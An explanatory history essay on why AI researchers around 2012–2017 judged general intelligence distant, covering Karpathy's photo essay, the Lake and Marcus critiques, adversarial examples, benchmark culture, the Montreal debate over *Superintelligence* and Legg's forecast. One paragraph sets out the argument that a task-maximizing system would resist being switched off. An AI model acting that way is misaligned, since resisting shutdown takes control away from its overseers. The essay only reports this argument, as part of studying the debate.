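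## What technical reasons did they give for thinking general intelligence was far off?

Ten days after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence, Karpathy (2012) asked in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* what a computer would have to know to find a photograph funny. He concluded that the field was "very, very far" from building such a machine. His essay contains most of the technical reasons researchers gave over the next five years for thinking that general intelligence was far off.

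### A foot on the scale

The photograph dates from August 9, 2010, and shows a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin, according to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. President Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, is weighing himself, and Obama has put his toe on the scale. Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out:

- The room has mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
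- The man is standing on a scale. It covers only a few white pixels, so the viewer infers it from his pose and from how people use such objects.
- Obama's foot is pressing on the scale. A scale measures force, so it will show too high a weight.
- The man can't see the foot and probably doesn't feel it. In a few seconds the number will confuse him, and people are sensitive about their weight.
- The people behind him expect his confusion and are laughing about it.
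- Presidents rarely play pranks like this, which makes it funnier.

Karpathy estimated that a viewer does all this in half a second, well within the limit of Ng's later one-second rule. Karpathy himself mistook the locker room for a hallway.

He saw no way to get from existing methods to this kind of understanding. The field tested its programs on assigning one label to a picture or drawing a box around each object. Other groups worked on recognizing poses and actions, but he called this work "specific, disconnected" and said it only half worked. Nobody had an algorithm that could combine the pieces, or a dataset that could teach a program how a scale works. He rejected the idea that a clever learning algorithm needed only far more images, video and perhaps text, because too many pieces were missing, including the right training data in the right form. He suspected that a machine would need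 a body and years of continuous experience of the world.

Karpathy did not mention AlexNet. A program that labeled every picture perfectly would still miss the joke.

The photograph became a standing challenge. Azerbayev (2023) used it in *Flamingo*, a set of slides for a Yale course, to introduce the 2022 DeepMind model of the same name. The model joined a language model to an image network. Its developers kept both fixed and trained only the connecting layers, using web pages that mix text and pictures, as well as captioned images and videos. Knowledge about scales and embarrassment could therefore come from the text DeepMind had used to train the language model.

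In May 2022, Roman Ring of DeepMind posted Flamingo's answers to questions about the photograph. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* reports that Karpathy found the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong, and the questions had guided the model heavily. He couldn't tell whether the model got the joke, but thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

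There are no careful published tests of current models on this photograph. A good answer would be weak evidence, because Karpathy's explanation of the joke has been on the web since 2012 and may be in the training text. Tests on other jokes are more informative. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), the best model that worked from the image picked the right caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon from five options 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Three years later, models were writing explanations of jokes. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that an online comic showing a man gluing captions to cats was taking captioned cat pictures literally. But in *Humor in Pixels* (2025), judges preferred explanations written by people in 48 of 70 cases.

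In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed to solve a year earlier, though it described the overall progress as modest. Both are general-purpose models rather than systems built to explain photographs of presidents.

### Three claims in one

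Karpathy's essay moves quickly between three claims, and so did much of the later debate:

- Today's systems are not general.
- Today's method cannot produce a general system.
- General systems are many years away.

Claims about a system, a method and a timeline need different evidence. One failed test can show that a system is not general, but showing that a method can't produce a general system requires a reason that would still hold with larger networks, more data and different training tasks. A forecast in years also depends on how quickly people will find whatever is missing, which a list of missing abilities doesn't show. A researcher could believe that deep learning was inadequate but that someone would improve on it within five years, or that it was adequate but powerful enough computers were 50 years away.

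Hardly anyone disputed that the systems were narrow. The arguments below are more interesting as evidence about the method.

### One network for each task

In 2015 DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score expected if the program takes action a when the screen shows s and then plays as well as possible. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

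DQN matched or beat a professional game tester on 29 of 49 games. This looked like a step toward generality, but Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that DeepMind had used the same design for every game but trained a new network for each, so a network that had mastered one game could not play another. A trained network could also fail when its own game was changed. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described an experiment on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A more advanced successor to DQN failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

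In 2016, other groups were already training one network on several games, with modest benefits. The larger change came from pairing images with text. In *Vision + Language (and Foundation Models)*, slides from a Stanford course that Li helps to teach, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) contrast the old practice of building a specialized model for each task with using one pretrained model for many. Their main example, CLIP, uses one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a phrase. Training makes the two lists similar when the phrase belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't.

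To classify a picture, a user writes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a plane", and CLIP picks the one that best matches it. In the slides' example, a picture of a dog scores 0.27 with "dog", and 0.13 and 0.09 with the two wrong categories. Adding a category requires only a new phrase. CLIP matched the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. "One network per task" therefore accurately described the systems of 2012 to 2016, but it was a poor guide to what their training method could do, since CLIP was also trained with gradient descent and backpropagation.

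### Too many examples

MNIST contains about 6,000 examples of each handwritten digit. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can usually recognize another, and can also copy the letter, divide it into strokes and invent similar letters.

Lake and two colleagues had built a program that came close to this. It represented a letter as a small program for moving a pen, assembled from a library of simple movements. From a single image, it inferred which movements had probably produced the letter. It then recognized new examples as well as people did, and better than the convolutional networks of the time. It could learn from so little partly because its designers had built in the knowledge that letters consist of pen strokes. That knowledge doesn't help with a photograph of a dog, so the program showed that learning from one example was possible but not how to do it in general.

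Marcus made the same complaint using an invented word, "schmister", which he defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but the networks of 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a definition. Present-day language models can learn a new word from a user's one-sentence definition and apply it in the next sentence.

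Vision systems depended on labeled data for longer than language systems did. According to Azerbayev's slides, most vision systems still needed supervised training in 2022. That year, The Decoder reported that Flamingo beat the best existing systems on seven tasks, using only 32 examples of each task and no change to its weights. Other researchers had tuned models for those tasks on thousands of labeled examples.

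Networks still needed a lot of data, however. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, about 300 times as many images as the ImageNet contest provided. People had written the text, so "no labels" is, as the Stanford slides put it, "a bit misleading". Instead of paying for labels, researchers used this kind of text, which was free and much more plentiful. The critics were right that networks learned less from each example than people do, but this mattered less for building capable systems than the critics had expected.

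### Memory, reasoning and planning

An image network kept nothing from one picture to the next, and the memory networks of 2015 had solved only toy problems. Lake and colleagues chose Frostbite, one of DQN's worst games, as their main evidence of weak planning. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding animals and cold water, and has to enter the finished igloo before time runs out. DQN relied on learned estimates of future score instead of simulating what each jump would lead to, so it had to discover long sequences of good moves by trial and error.

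| Player | Playing time | Score, as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Random moves | none | about 1.5% |

Two members of the group, Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes they scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single games, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The test was informal and had only two players, but the gap is too large to dismiss. People can also change goals without retraining, while a DQN would need new training for each goal. Lake and colleagues gave the examples of trying for the lowest possible score and beating a friend "but just barely".

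DQN's slow learning was stronger evidence that general intelligence was far off than its final scores were. By the time Lake and colleagues wrote, improved versions of DQN that used the same general method had already reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score.

One reviewer of their draft objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person brings years of experience to the game and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and a machine that learns like a person shouldn't either. The reply is good, but it also weakens the case against neural networks, because if the human advantage comes from earlier experience, a network with extensive earlier training might gain some of it too, without a new kind of mechanism.

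On reasoning about text, Marcus cited a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. The networks answered questions by marking words in a paragraph, and one correctly identified John Elway as the winning quarterback in an old Super Bowl. Jia and Liang then added a false sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented game, the "Champ Bowl". Adding sentences like this reduced the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. The models had evidently learned to look for words that resembled the question, which the original test could not reveal.

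The situation has since almost reversed. Language models now solve hard mathematical problems and write large programs, both of which take long chains of steps. In June 2026, Understanding AI tested the worry that models were improving dramatically at mathematics and coding but only a little at seeing.

### Common sense and causes

Around the end of 2014, several laboratories published networks that wrote captions for photographs. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI*, a machine-learning practitioner's post, cited these programs and DQN in reply to people who thought "true AI" was just around the corner. The developers of the captioning programs also knew the programs' limits. In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014), Karpathy and Li examined their network's caption "woman in bikini is jumping over hurdle". The sentence was not in the training data,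 so the network had composed it, but the hurdle was a volleyball net. They suspected that the network had learned sentence templates and filled them in with words suggested by the textures in the image.

Lake and colleagues used captions from a later version of this program to illustrate their main argument. They distinguished pattern recognition, which predicts a label or score, from model building, which explains how a situation came about and what would happen if it changed. The captions often named the right objects but missed the forces acting on them or what the people were trying to do.

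By two months of age, babies expect objects to be solid and to keep existing. Lake and colleagues favored the theory that people go on to develop a rough simulator, something like the physics software in a video game, that can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. Such a simulator can also answer new questions, such as what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or replaced one with lead. Facebook's PhysNet, a convolutional network, also judged whether towers would fall, and did as well as people on photographs of real ones. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to answer that single question about towers of two to four cubes.

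They made a similar argument about understanding people. If A walks toward a box and B steps in the way, B seems to be hindering A. But if the box contains something dangerous and A doesn't know it, B is protecting A. A program that relied on visual cues would need another rule for every such variation, while a person considers what A and B want and know. Understanding Karpathy's photograph requires the same kind of inference, because Nicholson doesn't know about the foot and the people laughing do.

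Lake and colleagues did not rule out that neural networks could learn such models, and they expected future networks to have some. They took no position on whether people are born with them. Asked whether a system like PhysNet could become as flexible as a person without simulating the scene, they answered, "We are not sure". But they doubted that training a network only to predict would be enough.

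Marcus was more pessimistic. He quoted questions that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope" of what deep learning was appropriate for, and that as far as he knew nobody had tried to solve them that way. Language models now answer such questions easily, having learned to do so mostly from text and without the body that Karpathy had suspected a machine would need.

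Part of the complaint still applied to later systems. According to the Stanford slides, researchers found in 2022 that CLIP could not distinguish "there is a mug in some grass" from "there is some grass in a mug". It matched the objects and ignored how they were related. Image generators had the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes five test prompts from June 2022, on which the best program scored zero. Asked for a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on an astronaut elsewhere in the picture. The blog's author had bet that programs would soon overcome this, and about three years later the judge agreed he had won.

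### Pictures that fool a network

Some surprising evidence came from inside the field. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

To make an adversarial example, the team kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the picture instead. Let x be a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let l be a wrong label, such as "ostrich". The aim is to find the smallest change r for which the network gives x + r the label l. No practical method finds it exactly, so the program minimizes

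c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network toward "ostrich", and c sets the balance between them. Backpropagation can supply the gradient, because it can carry the error all the way down to the pixels.

The team used this method to make AlexNet label a bus and other objects as ostriches. Over 64 examples, pixel values changed by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. The method worked on every picture the team tried, on every network.

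Random noise had a much weaker effect than changing pixels in particular combinations. On MNIST, such combinations, with changes averaging 0.065, made one network misclassify all its training images, although its error on normal test images was only 1.5%. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the same training images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them.

These combinations could also fool other networks. The team trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, altered test digits to fool one of them, and enlarged the changes to 0.1. The other network got 43% of these digits wrong, compared with 2.7% when the digits were altered by random noise of the same size.

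A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions, which add up weighted inputs. Suppose a unit receives all 150,528 numbers of an AlexNet image and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If every number changes by 0.0065 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0065, or about 9.8. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.025. They argued that this linearity also explained why one network's adversarial examples fool another.

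A change too small for a person to notice could make a network mistake a bus for an ostrich. A network could therefore match people's scores on ImageNet while using different information, so "human-level" accuracy did not prove that it saw as people do. This was good evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of understanding, but weaker evidence that general intelligence was far off, because a machine could see differently from people and still do most of what they do. Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for simple linear classifiers, so the fault was not specific to deep networks. Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, was still telling audiences a year later that large networks could match people at quick perception.

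Marcus wrote in 2018 that four years of active research had produced no robust solution to the problem of images that fool neural networks. By then other groups had 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle and had altered stop signs so that a network classified them as speed limit signs. This was a serious problem for anyone building a driverless car, whatever it implied about intelligence.

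### Was deep learning approaching a wall?

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued most directly that the method itself was inadequate. By his own account, he had anticipated in a 2012 article, at the start of the revival, that deep learning would hit a "wall". In 2018 he listed ten limits, which included, besides those above, the difficulty of understanding a network's decisions, adding existing knowledge to it, and telling causes from correlations. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many, but said that reaching AGI would require other techniques as well. He had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a company that worked on alternatives.

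Marcus traced most of the ten problems to a 1997 experiment. He had trained small networks to copy even numbers written in binary, then tested them on odd ones. Given 15, or 1111, a network typically answered 14, or 1110. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the network to turn on its last output. Adding units or layers did not help. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond the range those examples cover.

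The training data in this experiment fit both "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well. A person picks the first rule because copying is already familiar, so the reviewer's question about earlier experience in Frostbite applies here too. Marcus could answer that babies have little experience, yet seven-month-olds in his own research had picked up abstract patterns from two minutes of artificial speech. Still, a small network trained from scratch on one task could not show what a large one would do after training on millions of different texts. With that much training, many new problems fall within the range of the examples, even if the network is no better at going beyond it.

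Marcus opened his paper with a remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular neural network library Keras. Chollet said on December 18, 2017, that the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017 in vision, speech and most other areas that deep learning had transformed.

Chollet was right about the main benchmarks, since the best programs had little left to gain on ImageNet and the Switchboard phone calls. But programs were nearing the top scores on these benchmarks before they had solved the underlying problems. The Stanford slides show that networks trained on ImageNet did badly on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of the same kinds of objects from odd angles, and that CLIP did far better. Chollet's remark concerned particular applications, but Marcus used it to introduce an argument about deep learning as a whole.

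Neither Marcus nor Lake and colleagues said how many years general intelligence would take, and Karpathy said only "very, very far". He gave an estimate in October 2025, in an interview excerpted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), basing it on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He said the remaining problems seemed difficult but solvable, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

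## Why was general intelligence rarely discussed inside the field?

Karpathy, Lake and Marcus put their doubts about general intelligence in writing, but most of the people who trained neural networks between 2012 and 2016 published nothing on the question. Those who thought the goal was very far off had little reason to discuss it. There were also social reasons for their silence, since earlier researchers had promised too much and suffered for it, and the field now rewarded people for better scores on particular tasks.

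Topics that people rarely discuss leave few records, and nobody seems to have counted how often researchers of the period talked about general intelligence. The evidence is therefore mostly interviews, word counts and memories.

### A name to avoid

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. *Science* wrote about the perceptron, a neural network of the same era, under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?" Koch and Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that researchers relied on such publicity because they had no agreed way to show progress. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on language and computers, used the term "the fallacy of the first step" for the underlying mistake of assuming that a machine that does one humanlike thing must be on the way to general intelligence.

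The worst damage came in the 1980s. Companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. The programs failed at ambitious tasks such as medical diagnosis, and funding collapsed late in the decade, a slump called an AI winter. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at the time, recalled that "AI" became "a dirty word" because of the hype.

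These memories still mattered when deep learning took off. In a 2013 post addressed to the media, LeCun wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype". Marcus quoted the post in his column *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014). LeCun's post is better evidence than most because he wrote it during the period and was warning against exaggerating his own kind of work.

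The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2016) found a similar pattern over a longer period. Its investigator looked up many old predictions in their original context and concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Many of them had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. The investigator had read or skimmed several histories of the field but had not surveyed its members, so this is an informed impression.

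The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says that until recently neural network researchers were more likely to promote their work as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI. He says this was because the AI winter had left a stigma and because supporters of symbolic AI dominated the main AI association, so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested.

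Cardon and colleagues found the same separation in citations. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked authors who were often cited together. An algorithm divided the 100 most cited authors into two groups, with Hinton and LeCun in one and the founders of symbolic AI in the other. A student trained in machine learning could therefore learn the field's methods without joining the community that had set out to build a machine with general intelligence.

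Connectionism, the older name for the neural network approach, had its own bad reputation. According to Cardon and colleagues, that was why a group including Rumelhart and Hinton called its work "parallel distributed processing" in the 1980s.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) gave a less defensive explanation. Terrence Sejnowski, who developed an early method for training multilayer networks with Hinton and became president of the foundation that runs NIPS, wrote that the early goals of machine learning were "more modest" than those of AI. Machine learning researchers began with practical problems in perception, language and movement instead of aiming directly at general intelligence.

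Some researchers had much larger aims than their papers on narrow problems, such as recognizing handwritten digits, would suggest. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that for most of a career that began in 1986 he had wanted to understand the principles of intelligence and how people might construct it. He worked on the hypothesis that a few simple principles would be enough.

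The case that researchers avoided the word "AI" is strong for the 1990s and 2000s but weaker for the years after AlexNet. In *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Katz (2017) counted uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its use in academic and media sources combined rose most sharply in 2013, and the share of NIPS papers containing it roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Researchers can use the phrase without applying it to their own work, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they do not suggest that researchers increasingly avoided it.

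Katz, a critic of the technology industry, attributes the revival of the term "artificial intelligence" to large companies, which hired academics to run their new AI laboratories. Sejnowski attributes it to the press. By the end of 2013, LeCun, who had just warned against hype, was running Facebook's AI lab. The term was now associated with image and speech recognition, and researchers could use it routinely without meaning a general machine.

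### Scores on one task

In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to measure what it achieved. He proposed a contest in which teams would run their programs on data they had not seen before. The most accurate program would win the grant, on condition that every team shared its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won clearly.

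Koch and Peterson regard these contests as a turning point for the whole field. Researchers had argued for decades about what intelligence was, and a contest let them make progress without settling the argument. In Koch and Peterson's account, AI researchers had seen themselves as building a general mind, and the contests turned them into engineers who improved a score on a task somebody else had chosen. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". Over time, a record score became practically required for publication at the main machine-learning conferences.

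Researchers had no test set that could show whether neural networks would lead to general intelligence. By contrast, a graduate student in 2014 who reduced the error on ImageNet by one percentage point had a publishable result that any reviewer could check against a table.

Accuracy also displaced other measures relevant to generality. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a program's accuracy against the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone had largely replaced these curves. Learning from few examples was one of the abilities that Lake and Marcus thought networks lacked, and researchers got no credit for improving it when papers reported only final scores.

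Koch and Peterson's study draws on archives, 45 interviews with people in universities, companies and government, and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. It is convincing about how benchmarks spread and how they affected careers. But Koch and Peterson counted papers on different methods, such as support vector machines and deep learning, not papers that discussed general intelligence. So they can't show that benchmarks ended discussion of general intelligence, which might have ended anyway after the failures of the 1980s.

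The history by Cardon and colleagues helps explain why neural network researchers relied on scores. Other machine-learning researchers had dismissed their methods as mathematically unsound, and they answered by pointing to how well their programs predicted, which Cardon and colleagues describe as bringing a new referee into the dispute. A group that had won by appealing to measurable results had good reason to avoid claims that nobody could measure. This inference goes beyond their account, which relies partly on interviews with only three French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival.

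The best-known benchmarks each measured a single skill. Tests of whether one method could work on many tasks were rare. One example was the set of 49 Atari games on which DeepMind tested its Deep Q-Network, although it had to train a separate network for each game.

### Bengio's group in Montreal

The most detailed inside account comes from David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal. He had assumed that AI as capable as people was at least a century away, but after taking Hinton's online course in late 2012, he concluded that it might be only a couple of decades away. He already worried that such machines could cause human extinction. In 2013 he became a master's student in Bengio's group, partly to find out what the experts thought.

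Krueger expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought much about it. He found that most had not thought about it, although he met a few who welcomed replacement.

The first conversation Krueger remembers took place over drinks, when another member of the lab asked what would happen once there was superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and that after that it was hard to predict. He explained that such a system would probably have grand ambitions and the technology to turn the planet's matter into something more useful to it. The others looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that anyone held such views.

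Krueger says he does not remember the conversation very well. But someone else had raised the subject and asked what would happen "once" superhuman AI existed, rather than whether it would, which complicates his conclusion. Members of the group could evidently discuss the idea for fun, but Krueger was unusual in treating it as a practical problem.

Krueger later went further, testifying to a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody was really thinking about it" and that for most of his time in the field extinction was a taboo topic, which researchers feared would harm their careers if they discussed it. He was urging legislators to act, and he named no one whose career had suffered. His recollection that colleagues mocked him is direct evidence of how they treated him, but weaker evidence of what other researchers were afraid to say.

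Bengio's 2023 essay, written after he had changed his mind about the danger, supports much of this account, though it does not describe a taboo. Bengio wrote that for most of his career he did not think about harmful uses of his research, because the results seemed "so far from human capabilities". He also thought he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Bengio thanks Krueger in the acknowledgments, and both men were looking back from a time when they considered the risk urgent.

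Rahtz (2017) describes a similar experience outside Montreal in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*. He was a student in Zurich who had become interested in AI about two years earlier. He was excited at first, but economists, philosophers and the mass media gradually made him uneasy. He does not mention AI researchers as a source of his unease.

### The quarrel over *Superintelligence*

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and might then destroy them. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings, and newspapers repeated them. Krueger remembers that nearly all the AI researchers he knew were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He also thinks the book did some good, because researchers who would have ignored the subject felt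 they had to defend themselves in public.

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico for a private conference on AI safety. The organizer, a new nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute, then released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed it. Statt (2015) conceded in the first sentence of his article for the technology site CNET that a machine able to enslave mankind was decades away, but his headline, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, gave a different impression.

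Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying about a mild open letter on AI. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm the public. He said one could worry about superintelligence, but "it's not that big of a worry for us", and he thought a few people should study it. Days later, Musk pledged $10 million for research through the institute, and the article's author added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

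The dispute soon reached the Montreal group's mailing list. Bengio had gone on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, and he sent the group the broadcast and an article. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the letter's research plan lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wide support, and he called for a radical shift of research toward the risks. The thread grew to 66 replies, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11.

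Krueger's opening email, which he has published, is better evidence than his memory of the talk over drinks, although he chose what to publish. It also shows how memory can simplify an argument. He now describes the article as a criticism of the open letter, but a passage he quoted at the time identifies it as the one in Popular Science, which defended the letter and criticized the journalists. Despite the alleged taboo, Bengio answered his student 11 times, and other people wrote about half the replies. Members of the group could argue about the subject at length once somebody insisted on discussing it.

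Bengio's public statements were less dismissive than the arguments Krueger remembers, one of which was that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. In 2012, Bengio called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm but added, "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024). In a January interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he said that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far and that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity".

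Bengio saw no sign of a program that could suddenly rewrite itself, because machines improved themselves only very slowly, from millions of examples and in specialized ways. Researchers still had to find out how to make machines learn without labels and understand language, and how to combine deep learning with reasoning. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio answered, "Absolutely." He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

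### The case for not worrying yet

Andrew Ng made the best-known argument against worrying about evil AI. In an interview from February 2015, preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He said people might colonize Mars in a few hundred years and overpopulation might then be a terrible problem, but nobody could work on it productively now. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know.

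Ng argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that people could not usefully make a machine safe before they knew how it would work. To support the first claim, he pointed to translation programs, which had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He was not arguing that dangerous AI was impossible. The interviewer had asked whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years, and noted that Ng didn't answer the question.

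Ng kept using the comparison in later talks. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but did not want to sit on one. He was more concerned about jobs, and told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of people losing their jobs to machines.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected that warnings about AI confused intelligence with autonomy. In remarks reproduced in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared fearing that AI would pursue its own purposes to fearing that a calculator would start making its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test.

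This is a good reply to stories about machines that wake up and rebel, but the research plan behind the open letter described a different danger. A system that chooses whichever actions are most likely to complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish the task if they did. It needs no malice and no purpose beyond the one people gave it. Ng and Etzioni were answering the version of the argument that appeared in the headlines, which was often not the one that the most worried researchers were defending.

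Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, used the theory of computation to test the idea of runaway intelligence against the growth of computing power and the difficulty of the problems involved (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). For some of these problems, every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. This is a reason to doubt that faster machines alone would produce an explosion of intelligence. But people face the same limits and manage with good approximations, so the limits do not rule out a machine surpassing them.

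Researchers also feared for their field. Littman (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*, wrote that fear must not guide AI research. Anyone who shared LeCun's view of the AI winters had a further reason for concern. If superhuman machines were not near, warning that they were would exaggerate progress as much as an investor's pitch does, and disappointed funders might then abandon useful work too. At first the warnings brought in money, since Musk's pledge paid for new research, but the researchers who remembered the 1980s worried about what would follow the boom.

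A reviewer quoted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) thought that the solution in Bostrom's book would fail and that the problem itself was probably not real, but agreed that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously. A defender of the open letter complained on Edge that scaremongering journalists were drowning out a sober research agenda. He compared safety research to the fire extinguishers and fire codes that people developed after they learned to make fire.

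The objection about distraction was partly reasonable, because job losses and military uses were closer than superintelligence and researchers' time was limited. But Selman wanted only a few people to study the distant problem, and the letter also covered near-term ones, so its signatories did not have to choose between the two.

Ng's comparison depended much more on his forecast. He was right that the work could wait if human-level AI was centuries away, but waiting was risky if it was a few decades away and learning to control it might take just as long. Bengio recalled in his 2023 essay that he had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the near end of that range fell within the working lives of the students on his mailing list.

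## Who believed at the time that this work led to general intelligence?

Krueger was unusual in Montreal for expecting human-level AI within a couple of decades. Since 2010, DeepMind in London had been hiring people who shared that expectation. Its founders and a few researchers elsewhere thought that learning machines would become generally intelligent within their lifetimes. Some of them had said so publicly before AlexNet.

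### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg started a doctorate in 2003 at the institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber worked, and by 2009 he was a researcher at University College London. At the end of that year, in a blog post titled *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The average of his estimates was 2028, because he also gave some weight to the 2030s, and he gave a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

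His argument began with computing power. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for 50 years, and he expected it to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that hardware would probably not be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

He looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had evidence that it learns from rewards much as some computer programs do, and leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how this worked. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and expected little help with it from neuroscientists for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would fill the gap within ten years, using deep belief networks (a product of the 2006 revival) or something similar.

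One commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that anyone so confident needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. He named Joshua Tenenbaum, who later co-wrote the critique by Lake and colleagues. Legg replied that cognitive science, Tenenbaum's field, seemed to him "shaky and speculative". He said that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection was good, and Legg did not really answer it.

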